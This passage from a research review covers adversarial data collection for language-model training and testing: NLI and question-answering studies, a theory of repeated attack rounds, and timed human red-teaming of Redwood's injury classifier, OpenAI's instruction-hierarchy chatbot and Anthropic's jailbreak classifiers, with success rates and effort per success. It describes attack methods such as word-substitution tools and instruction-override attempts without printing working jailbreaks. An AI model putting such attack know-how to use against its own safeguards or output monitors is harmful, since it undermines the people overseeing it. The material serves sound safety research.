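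The dynamic data also helped ALBERT, another language model, which nobody had tried to fool. ALBERT's accuracy was 69.1% before training on any of the new data, and rose to 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with standard data, a smaller advantage than for RoBERTa.

The comparison is less favourable to dynamic data on a fixed budget, because a dynamic example cost about twice as much as a standard one. Ten rounds of dynamic collection would cost about as much as 20 rounds of standard collection. Wallace and colleagues still consider dynamic data better value, since adding standard data had stopped improving results much.

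After twenty rounds, the models handled the ten passages better, but two existing tests detected no improvement in their general NLI ability. One test, HANS, catches models that rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. The other is a part of MNLI with kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data. Models from all three groups scored about the same on these tests as the initial model, which had seen none of the new hypotheses.

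### A second question-answering experiment

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) also compared standard and adversarial questions from randomly assigned workers. As in Kaushik's study, the target model stayed fixed and workers wrote five questions per passage. Every group received the same base pay, with a bonus for confirmed model errors. The training sets were much smaller than Kaushik's, with 2,000 validated questions each.

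The target was an ELECTRA model already trained on earlier adversarial questions and on machine-generated ones. Only 1.86% of the questions written to fool it produced a confirmed error, compared with 0.63% of the standard questions.

Bartolo and colleagues scored their models by word overlap, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. On the same 12 outside datasets, the average score was 52.0 after training on standard questions and 58.8 after training on adversarial ones, and no dataset's score fell. Scores on the three *Beat the AI* tests rose by 6 to 10 points. On SQuAD, whose ordinary questions had served as a model for the standard task, models trained on the adversarial set scored 0.7 points lower.

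The size of the gain is uncertain because Bartolo and colleagues report one score per training set and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. SearchQA and DROP account for more than 40% of the total improvement. The SearchQA score rose from 16.5 to 36.6, but it also varied by many points across the study's other training sets. Without these two datasets, the average gain is still a substantial 4.7 points, and scores rose on all ten of the remaining datasets.

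Selection can't explain this gain, because about 98% of the adversarial questions failed to fool the target. If the effect is real, it comes from what people write when they try to beat a strong model.

### Which explanations survive

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Bartolo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Question answering | NLI | Question answering |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 | 1 |
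| Target model | Fixed | Fixed or retrained | Fixed |
| Adversarial training examples | 11,330 or 14,556 | About 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Training examples per passage | 3–4 | About 700 | About 5 |
| Failed attempts used for training | Only in the random set | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on outside tests, compared with standard data | Clearly negative for the fooling set, slightly negative for the random set | None | Positive |

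**Number of rounds.** Wallace's results suggest that Kaushik's team stopped too early. But Bartolo's team found a benefit after one round with only 2,000 questions, so a benefit doesn't require many rounds. Comparing example counts across the studies also can't establish when adversarial data starts to outperform non-adversarial data. In Wallace's study, this happened after about 1,400 validated dynamic hypotheses, but that was already 140 per passage.

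Wallace and colleagues compared a fixed target model with a retrained one. Retraining helped, but data written against the fixed model also beat standard data in the end. A fixed target is therefore not enough to explain the losses in Kaushik's study.

Kaushik's study and Wallace's differed enormously in how heavily they reused passages, but neither varied this within the study. The hundredth person to write about a passage without a model may well repeat an obvious statement. A writer trying to fool a model that handles obvious statements correctly has a reason to look for something else. With thousands of fresh passages, standard writers are less likely to repeat each other, so adversarial collection may have less of an advantage. This would explain why standard data levelled off in Wallace's study, but an experiment would have to vary the number of passages to confirm it.

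Neither study varied the task either. Bartolo's team found a benefit in question answering, so the choice of task alone does not explain the conflict.

The choice of test best explains why the results differ. The specialists who wrote Wallace's main test used the same ten passages as the crowd, aimed for difficult examples and took some inspiration from ANLI's inference categories. Adversarial data helped on this test, as it did on the adversarial tests in Kaushik's study. The advantage disappeared when Wallace and colleagues used tests with other passages.

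The two studies also used different training data for their best-known results. Wallace's models trained on every validated hypothesis, whether or not it had fooled the target, so their training data is closer to Kaushik's random set than to the fooling set. On outside tests, RoBERTa scored 1.3 points lower when trained on the random set than on standard data, and Wallace's adversarial data made no difference. The studies therefore disagree little when similar training sets are compared.

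The conflict between the two question-answering studies is harder to explain. Measured by word overlap on the outside datasets, models trained on Kaushik's random set scored 1.9 points lower than models trained on standard data, while those trained on Bartolo's adversarial set scored 6.8 points higher. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, because it is more varied. Wallace's results suggest the opposite, since standard data was better at the start. Bartolo's writers may have written more useful questions because their target model was stronger, or checking every question may have removed more wrong answers. No study has varied these conditions one at a time.

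### Questions written with a model's help

Writing adversarial examples is slow, especially when the target model is hard to fool. Bartolo and colleagues therefore tested an assistant based on the language model BART. The writer marked an answer in the passage, and the assistant suggested a question, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. In some conditions, the assistant suggested the answer too. The researchers also varied which questions the assistant was trained on and how it selected suggestions, for example by prioritizing questions that the target model answered badly.

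The assistant made errors far easier to find. Without help, the adversarial group needed 4,863 seconds of work per confirmed error. This fell to 668 seconds in the fastest condition, where the assistant suggested questions and answers. The highest rate of confirmed errors was 9.5%, about five times the rate without help.

The questions did not become better training data overall. Some assisted sets raised scores on the hardest adversarial tests by up to 6 points. But on the 12 outside datasets, all 15 assisted adversarial sets scored below the unassisted set's 58.8. The two sets with error rates of about 9.5% scored 55.2 and 55.5. As in Kaushik's study, a higher share of successful attacks did not make a set more useful for training.

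The researchers then added 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to each set. This raised the unassisted adversarial score to 60.1 and the standard score to 56.1, narrowing the gap between them from 6.8 to 4.0 points. Two of the 15 assisted sets now scored higher than the unassisted one, but by less than a point, so the assistant was useful mainly for saving labour.

*WANLI* (2022) gave the model a larger role, with GPT-3 generating the NLI examples and people evaluating them, as Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023) describe in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* On every test in that comparison, a model trained on *WANLI* beat models trained on equally large subsets of MNLI, including a subset that AFLite had filtered for difficulty. Training on the new data alone lowered accuracy on MNLI's development set by about 10%, but mixing it with MNLI data kept the loss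 to about 1%. This is further evidence that mixing protects performance on the kind of data that developers mix in. These results don't measure the effect of adversarial writing, because the people involved weren't trying to fool a model.

### Combining several ways of finding errors

If adversarial data helps by adding variety, combining several methods of collection should help more than using one. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tested this with German hate speech and a small team of students and university staff. The team used a different method in each of four rounds:

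- In the first round, they wrote entries freely to fool the target model.
- In the second, they mostly checked German translations of Vidgen's English entries that the model had apparently misclassified.
- In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hateful, nearly all of which were harmless.
- In the fourth, they mainly edited difficult entries from earlier rounds to reverse the correct label.

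The researchers then added 800 examples from one round at a time to the model's existing training data and repeated each test ten times. On the German version of HateCheck, the original model's accuracy was 76.8%. The first round's examples raised it by 2.8 points, the second's by 1.2 and the fourth's by 1.3, while the third's lowered it by 2.1. A mixture of 800 examples from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points, and the whole training set, nearly ten times as large as the mixture, raised it by only 12.2.

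Some of this advantage probably comes from balance between the labels. Almost three quarters of the second round's entries were hateful, compared with 1.5% of the third's, so a model trained on either could learn to favour one label. But training on the first round, which was nearly balanced, still gave much worse results than training on the mixture, so variety in the methods seems to matter too. Goldzycher and colleagues had no group that wrote entries without a model, so they can't tell how much adversarial writing contributed.

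### Current language models

The experiments with both standard and adversarial writers used BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT, which are far smaller than current language models. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of human adversarial writing on a current model.

Recent safety training often uses another model to generate the attacks. *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, with the attacker rewriting 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts. The paper compares its method with untreated models, another automated training method and defences that operate while a model is answering, but not with a model trained on attacks written by people.

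*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) uses human-written attacks to train a detector of malicious prompts. The system starts with attacks found in real use, public test sets, a company's internal findings and entries from crowdsourced hacking challenges, then adds machine-generated variations. Because it pools all these sources, the human writers' contribution to any improvement in the detector cannot be isolated.

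To measure that contribution, researchers would have to randomly assign people to write with or without a target model, then train copies of one current model on equal amounts of text from each group. They would also need to train a third copy on machine-written attacks to find out whether people add anything that automated methods do not.

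## A mathematical model of repeated rounds

The longest campaign on record in 2022 had 20 rounds, so experiments haven't shown whether models would keep improving if the crowd kept attacking them. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models an idealised campaign with unlimited data and very capable writers, and derives the error rate it is certain to reach. In this model, three rounds guarantee a large improvement if the classifiers are accurate enough to begin with, but further rounds may add nothing.

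### Fitting and attacking in turn

Let D be the distribution of all the inputs that matter, such as every comment a filter might encounter. The campaign starts from standard data, D₀, which may differ from D. Each round t then has three steps:

1. Model builders fit a classifier, hₜ, to the current training mix, which in the first round is just D₀. They always get its error rate on that mix down to ε or less.
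2. Writers attack hₜ. Its error region, Eₜ, is the set of all inputs that it mislabels, and the writers return a random sample of D restricted to Eₜ. Common errors therefore turn up more often than rare ones.
3. The organisers make the next training mix from equal parts of D₀ and the samples from E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₜ.

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each input. The campaign succeeds if the vote's error rate on D is far below ε. The target is this strict because the few inputs that a single classifier gets wrong may be the ones that matter most. The model assumes two labels and at least one available classifier that would label every input correctly.

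If ε were zero, every new classifier would correctly label all the errors found so far. No two classifiers would share an error, so a vote of three would always be right.

If ε is positive, the classifiers can share errors, but only a few. Suppose D₀ is the same as D. The first classifier then fails on at most a share ε of all inputs. Those failures make up half of the second training mix, and h₂ has an error rate of at most ε on the whole mix, so it fails on at most a share 2ε of them. The first two classifiers therefore fail together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all inputs. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third classifiers and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these bounds, 11ε², which is 2.75% for ε = 5%.

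The guarantee weakens if the standard data come from a distribution other than D. The limit becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two available classifiers disagree. With ε = 1% and d = 10%, the limit rises from 0.11% to 0.91%, which removes most of the guaranteed improvement.

### Why a fourth round may add nothing

Shirali and colleagues also proved that more rounds cannot guarantee a much lower error rate. For any number of rounds, there is a distribution D and a sequence of classifiers that follows all the rules while the vote's error rate never falls below ε²/8.

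For example, suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of sentence, D₀ is the same as D, and ε is 10%.

| Round | Kinds the new classifier gets wrong | Its error rate on its training mix | Its error rate on all sentences | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 and 11–19 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 3 | 1 and 20–28 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 1 and 29–37 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

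In the second round, half of the training mix is ordinary text, and the classifier fails on ten of the 100 kinds in it. The other half contains only kinds 1–10, and the classifier fails only on kind 1. Unlike the first classifier, it labels kinds 2–10 correctly, but it fails on kinds 11–19, which the first labelled correctly. The third classifier labels kinds 11–19 correctly but fails on another nine. When the three classifiers vote, the majority is wrong only on kind 1. The fourth classifier also corrects nine kinds and fails on nine others, so the vote does not improve.

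The classifier keeps getting kind 1 wrong even though the writers find it every round. The classifier is allowed to be wrong on 10% of the training mix, and kind 1 always stays below that limit. It makes up 7.75% of the fourth mix, and its share approaches 10% in later rounds without reaching it.

This example runs out of new kinds after 11 rounds. The construction in the proof avoids that by using smaller error regions. For ε = 10%, it has 800 kinds, and each classifier fails on 20 of them, including one that all the classifiers share. From the 21st round on, classifiers can fail on the error regions of earlier ones again, because by then at least one region makes up no more than 5% of the training mix, and a classifier can fail on all of it without exceeding its limit. The vote's error rate stays at 0.125% however many rounds follow.

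The theorems do not rule out that later rounds help in other cases, because the guaranteed error rate after three rounds, 11ε², is 88 times the lower bound of ε²/8.

### Voting on the results of votes

Shirali and colleagues then proposed a hierarchical design, aiming for a lower floor. The organisers run three ordinary rounds and combine the resulting classifiers by vote into a single classifier, g₁. Writers attack g₁, and its errors go into the starting mix for a second block of three rounds, which produces g₂. The errors of g₁ and g₂ go into the starting mix for a third block, which produces g₃. The final label is the majority choice of g₁, g₂ and g₃.

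The first vote fails on a share of inputs proportional to ε², and each later block can fail on a share of those inputs proportional to ε. The final error rate is therefore at most proportional to ε³. The exact upper bound is 543ε³ if D₀ equals D, and the lower bound is ε³/2.

| ε | Three rounds: guaranteed error rate | Any number of ordinary rounds: floor | Hierarchical design: guaranteed error rate | Hierarchical design: floor |
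|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 0.03% | 6.8% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

The hierarchical guarantee is better only if ε is below about 2%. At 10%, neither design guarantees any improvement over the first classifier. The real error rates would probably be lower than these limits, which come from adding up worst cases.

The design needs nine rounds instead of three, so it takes about three times as much writing and checking if the rounds are equally large. A third layer would need 27 rounds. The organisers can't save time by running the blocks in parallel, because separate groups of writers might find the same weaknesses.

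### Simulations without writers

The stalling theorem describes a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the ordinary design to see whether similar stalling happens by itself. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset. On each dataset they first trained a small neural network, which labelled 73% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 68% of the SNLI training pairs correctly. They kept only the examples that the network labelled correctly, which ensured that a network of the same kind could label all the remaining data correctly.

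In each round, the researchers trained a new network and then gave more weight to the examples it misclassified. They repeated the whole process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. On both datasets, the average error rate of the networks' vote levelled off above zero, although zero was attainable.

To test whether the cause resembled the worst case, they took each pair of networks in a run and measured the share of the pair's common errors that the vote also made. In the worst-case construction this share is 100%, because all the classifiers make the same small set of errors. On CIFAR-10, the average share after four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error rate after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the share after six rounds correlated at 0.68 with the error rate after 20. The vote's error rate at those early points did not significantly predict the final one (correlations of 0.18 and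 −0.27).

This moderately supports the proposed mechanism, which explains about a fifth of the variation between runs on CIFAR-10 and just under half on SNLI. It doesn't support another of the paper's conclusions, that runs stay good or bad. If that were true from the start, early error rates should have predicted the final ones. The networks were also tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and far less capable than the language models used in real campaigns.

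### How real campaigns differ

Real writers sample only part of the error region. Williams and colleagues expected ANLI's writers to explore widely at first and then converge on the kinds of reasoning that the current model handled worst. Errors that nobody finds never enter the training mix, so the guarantee for three rounds no longer holds. Biased writers might still prevent a stall, though Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming ideal writers makes their negative result stronger, since even ideal writers cannot prevent one. In the example above, kind 1 survives because it never makes up more than 10% of the mix. Writers who started each round with the tricks that had worked in the last one would submit kind 1 much more often, and the next classifier would have to learn it.

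Wrong or arbitrary labels make the outlook worse. Suppose that 5% of inputs have random labels and that each classifier's error rate is within one percentage point of the best possible. The first classifier will fail on half of the randomly labelled inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs, and its errors on the rest will add at most another 1%. Randomly labelled inputs therefore make up at least 71% of its error region and at least 38% of the second training mix. Shirali and colleagues prove that noise can remain a large share of the mix for many rounds if it is common compared with ε. Validators remove many mislabelled texts, but Nie and colleagues left part of ANLI's training set unchecked.

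The theory also assumes a fixed set of possible classifiers and a fixed ε. ANLI's organisers replaced BERT with RoBERTa after the first round, and a stronger model can lower ε. Halving ε cuts both the guaranteed error rate and the floor to a quarter, so better models can end a stall, but the improvement then comes from the models rather than the extra rounds.

Fitting each new mix is harder in practice than in the theory. After training on ANLI's first round, BERT still failed on about 56% of that round's test items, all of which had fooled the first model. In an equal mix of old and new data, these failures alone would make ε at least 28%. The limit of 11ε² would then be at least 86%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

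Finally, the guarantee applies to a vote, but most campaigns use only their newest model, so they can do worse than the theory predicts. In the example, the newest classifier is wrong 10% of the time in every round, and only the vote improves. Wallace and colleagues also used a single model, which they kept training on all the data so far.

The floor of ε²/8 holds for any weights that the organisers give to whole rounds, but they could get below it by giving extra weight to individual texts that fooled several classifiers. Boosting, an established machine-learning method, does this. In the example, it would raise kind 1 to 25% of the third training mix, so the third classifier could no longer ignore it. Shirali and colleagues show that a version of boosting keeps the error rate after t rounds to at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2), which approaches zero as t grows. They consider it impractical because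 the organisers would have to calculate weights over all possible inputs and draw samples from D itself, which they may be unable to do.

### Why twenty rounds could still help

In the 20-round NLI experiment, adversarial data kept improving the model long after the third round. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves only that a stall can occur for some distribution and some sequence of classifiers.

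The experiment's error rate was also far above the floor. The best model was wrong on 15.6% of the expert-written test. If ε were about that large, the floor would be roughly 0.3%.

In the theory, each round supplies unlimited data about the current errors, while in the experiment the dynamic group gained only about 350 validated hypotheses per round. Many of the later improvements could simply reflect the growing amount of data. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data had begun to level off. This could be the kind of stall the theorem describes, but disputed labels or writers running out of ideas about the same ten passages could also cause it.

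Shirali and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the bottlenecks in earlier campaigns are inherent in the design. Their theorem shows that the design can cause a bottleneck, but not that it caused any particular one. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group claims only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

### Later theory

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) places these campaigns in a broader theory of models that change the data they later learn from. For example, a traffic forecast changes traffic when drivers avoid a road it predicts will be busy. The survey explains when repeated retraining converges, but it adds no new theorem about stalling.

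Retraining has reached a stable point when the current model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to such a point if s < γ/β. Here s measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the training loss, and γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than 0.1% of its original size.

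Adversarial collection may often fail to meet this condition. If a classifier is nearly always right, a small adjustment can replace most of its errors with different ones, so the writers' next sample may be completely different. The theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. Even if retraining settles, the final model need not be accurate, because a different model might have a lower error rate on the data that its own use would produce.

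## Timed attacks: how much effort it takes to fool a trained model

The theory defines error rates over a fixed distribution of inputs, but attackers don't sample from that distribution. They look for the few inputs that a filter misses and adjust each attempt based on how it responded to the last one. A filter that misses one injurious sentence in 30,000 would look perfect in most tests of 1,000 sentences, but it gives little protection if an attacker needs only 15 minutes to find a sentence it misses.

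Testing a model on a fixed set of old attacks is more realistic, and adversarial training usually raises scores on such sets. But people wrote those attacks against an earlier model, and the next attacker can adapt to the new one. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a small chatbot model to resist attempts to override its instructions. The model's score on one of the company's fixed tests rose from 44% to 100%, so that test can no longer reveal any weakness. People who could adapt their attacks still succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments. The tasks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the perfect score clearly did not mean the model could no longer be fooled.

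Fixed tests can also undervalue a defence. Guo and colleagues added an output monitor, a second model that checks each reply before release. The monitor seemed to add little to the trained model on fixed tests, but it greatly slowed the progress of an attacking program that learned from its failures.

### Measuring effort

Researchers can instead let people attack the model and measure how much work each success takes. If the attackers spend a total time T and validators confirm S successes, the time per success is T/S. Researchers can also measure the work in attempts, as ANLI did in each round, or in money. The cost per validated success includes the attackers' pay, any bonuses and the validators' pay, so it rises if attackers submit many examples that validators reject.

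T has to include the time of people who gave up. Suppose two people fool a model after 10 and 20 minutes, and a third stops after an hour without success. The average over the successful attackers is 15 minutes, but the group spent 90 minutes on two successes, or 45 minutes per success. The error from leaving out failed attempts grows as the model improves, because more people give up. An average over successes alone could fall after training if only the quickest attackers still succeeded.

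Dividing T by S is the right estimate if successes arrive at a constant rate. The chance that one person succeeds within time t is then

1 − exp(−tS/T)

Researchers can also use the formula when a campaign of length T produces no successes. If a success took T/3 on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be exp(−3), or about 5%, so they can be fairly confident that the true average is at least T/3.

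Real rates are rarely constant. Attackers speed up when they discover a trick and slow down when they run out of ideas. People also differ, so after an hour, those still trying may mostly be people who will never succeed.

Better tools reduce the time per success even if the model is unchanged, and higher pay can attract more skilled people and keep them working longer. As with fooling rates, a comparison of two models is therefore fair only if the people, pay and tools are the same for both.

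### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether adversarial training could make one kind of failure extremely rare. They chose a failure that was harmless in itself. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted as an injury, including illness and death.

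The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. It estimated the probability that each sentence was injurious, and the researchers set the threshold for rejection at about 0.2%. At this setting it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little harm to quality, because the story-writing model could generate replacements. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones in slightly over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss.

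The researchers then trained the classifier on three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, which produced another 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote existing snippets with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904.

The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how far they would lower the score. Whenever the researchers added attacks to the training data, they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so a larger dataset can't explain any improvement.

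In the main timing experiment, each contractor attacked a randomly chosen version of the classifier each day, without knowing which one. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other people checked every successful rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers divided the total time spent on rewriting, including abandoned attempts, by the number of successes.

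A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the effort in both columns, but the tool cancelled most of that benefit. Attackers with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the trained classifier, while attackers without it needed 20 minutes to fool the untrained one.

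The doubling did not show up in an ordinary test. Among 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after training. With so few misses, the test could not have distinguished the two versions even if one were considerably more reliable on ordinary stories.

### What a doubling is worth

Suppose 100 people each attack the classifier for ten hours, or 60,000 minutes in total. At a constant rate, they would expect about 4,600 successes with the tool before training and 2,300 after it. Without the tool, they would expect 3,000 before training and about 1,360 after it.

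Doubling the time per success makes less difference to a single attacker who needs only one success, whose chance of finding one within an hour would fall from 99% to 90%. The time per success would have to rise from 13 minutes to 1,000 hours, slightly more than 12 doublings, to reduce the whole group's expected number of successes to one. There is no reason to assume that later doublings would be as easy as the first.

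These calculations treat every success as equally bad, but the successes against the trained classifier seemed somewhat milder. A researcher who didn't know which version each example had fooled rated ten examples per version, and the average severity fell with training. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small, only one person rated it, and the contractors had no reason to look for severe injuries. When members of the research team used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

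### Why Redwood revised its account

Redwood Research first announced these results as progress towards highly reliable systems. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, it later called the tone of the original blog post "too positive" and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. The team had aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anybody could tell. Training did not reduce the failure rate on randomly chosen stories or remove the worst failures. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold.

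Redwood Research gives several possible reasons for the weak result. The instructions told contractors to get the lowest score they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases where the injury was only implied. A classifier trained on borderline cases has little chance to learn about the blatant ones it also misses. Paying contractors for severity might have produced better training data.

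The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Many contractors kept repeating a simple tactic, much as some of Vidgen's hate-speech writers had reused templates.

The most serious doubt is whether the doubling reflects a general gain in reliability. Redwood suspects that much of it came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its attackers' text. The timing experiment cannot settle the question, because the training data included both handwritten and tool-assisted attacks. Settling it would require testing the classifier on a kind of attack absent from the training data. In AXRP's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the paper's lead author called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that the gains were against the kinds of attack used in training.

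A follow-up analysis suggests that the classifier had learned little about the attacks. With the threshold at 50% instead of about 0.2%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Training may have raised many scores just enough to cross the lower threshold, without making the classifier confident that the text described an injury. Redwood attributes this partly to the model's small size.

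Redwood does not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have led to a better result. That is reasonable, but the only evidence of success is that attackers took twice as long to fool the model with the kinds of attack it was trained on.

### People compared with algorithms

Time is a poor unit for comparing people with programs, because a program can query a model thousands of times while a person chooses one word. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) counted queries instead in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They gave 43 Mechanical Turk workers four film reviews each and asked them to replace individual words until a RoBERTa sentiment classifier changed its prediction. Workers couldn't add or delete words, and the review had to keep its meaning and remain grammatical. Four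 published algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people then judged the sentiment and naturalness of the results.

In the table, a "flip" is a review on which the classifier changed to the wrong answer, and a flip is valid if the judges still saw the original sentiment. The last column is an estimate from the published averages. It is the number of queries used on all reviews, including failures, divided by the number of valid flips.

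| Attacker | Reviews flipped | Share of flips that were valid | Mean queries for a valid flip | Queries per valid flip, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | about 50 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | about 1,100 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | about 570 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | about 19,000 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | about 170,000 |

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are far more efficient than the algorithms. Among the valid flips, people's reviews did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm, and people needed an average of 10.9 queries, while two of the algorithms needed thousands. But that average leaves out the reviews on which people failed and those whose meaning they changed. Including these raises the figure to about 50 queries and reduces people's advantage over the best algorithm from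 a factor of 27 to about 11.

Even this figure makes people look more efficient than they were. Their screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and the researchers didn't count the queries this required. The highlighting is calculated by removing one word at a time and checking how the classifier's confidence changes, so a 200-word review takes about 200 queries. Counting these queries could remove people's advantage over TextFooler and BAE, though not over SememePSO.

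People were also slow, taking 111 minutes on average to finish their four reviews, or roughly 100 minutes per valid flip. This probably overstates the work involved, because workers had to make at least 15 changes to each review even if an early one succeeded, and the times varied so much that some people may have taken long breaks. Still, the comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the unit. People look efficient if each query is expensive or likely to attract attention, but not if the attacker pays for labour by the hour.

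Academics with experience in language processing flipped fewer reviews in this task than the crowdworkers did. At Redwood, however, the researchers found worse failures than the contractors. Skill at attacking a model evidently depends on the task, so describing the attackers' qualifications can't replace recording how they performed.

### Human tests of a trained chatbot in 2026

OpenAI tested chatbots instead of classifiers but measured effort in a similar way. It trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an order of priority among instructions, so that a user could not, for example, persuade it to print a word the system's operator had banned. Another model generated the attacks during training. A short program could check whether a reply broke the operator's rule, so human validators were unnecessary.

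Guo and colleagues then recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, about half of whom had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one version of the chatbot with one of 19 types of task. Workers could refine their attacks after seeing the replies. In addition to base pay, the workers who succeeded on a given pairing shared a bonus pool of $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510 in total.

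| Target | Assignments | Mean attempts per assignment | Share of assignments with a success | Published success rate per attempt | Attempts per successful assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 91 |
| After training | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 448 |
| After training, with output monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 607 |

The main published success rates, 0.362, 0.117 and 0.071, are shares of assignments, not attempts. The original model was fooled in more than a third of assignments, but only about once in every 70 to 90 attempts. The last column, calculated here from the mean attempts and the share of successful assignments, includes the attempts of people who failed. It differs slightly from the published rates per attempt, possibly because those average each worker's own rate, which gives quick successes more weight.

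Training cut the success rate per assignment to about a third and raised the number of attempts per success about fivefold, because workers made more attempts per assignment against the trained model and still succeeded less often. The bounty encouraged this persistence because it was shared among the workers who succeeded, so each received more when the model was harder to fool.

The benefit of the output monitor is less certain. The two success rates correspond to about 31 and 19 successful assignments, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. Workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored model, which would lower the success rate per assignment even if each attempt had the same chance of working.

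With ten assignments each, 127 workers should have produced 1,270 results, but the table covers only 804. The paper does not explain the difference. If the missing assignments belonged to people who gave up early, the published rates overstate how easy the models were to fool.

### Large tests of Constitutional Classifiers

When successful attacks become very rare, a few dozen contractors are no longer enough. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened two larger tests of classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous scientific information. Participants had to find a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that would make the chatbot give detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden questions.

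In the paid test, the company invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. If successes occurred at a constant rate, this would imply at least 1,000 hours per success, with 95% confidence. The researchers estimated the total hours from usage logs, calibrated with the participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

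According to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the public test in February 2025. Four of them got through all eight questions, and the company judged that one had done so with a universal jailbreak. That averages about 925 hours for each person who got through all the questions, or 3,700 hours for a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded on the last two of the seven days, so a five-day test would have recorded no successes.

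The paid test used an earlier prototype that refused many harmless requests, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the classifiers became easier or harder to defeat. In 2025, human competitors defeated defences that had looked strong in fixed tests, including Anthropic's classifiers. Only 4.4% of 10,000 machine-generated attacks had succeeded against one version of those classifiers.

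*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a later version of the system with largely the same procedure, but asks participants to report how long each attack took to develop. Its total query count includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others may have joined for different reasons. This is a sensible way to avoid overstating the effort, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker whose queries the classifiers rarely flagged.

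## Collection campaigns for image models

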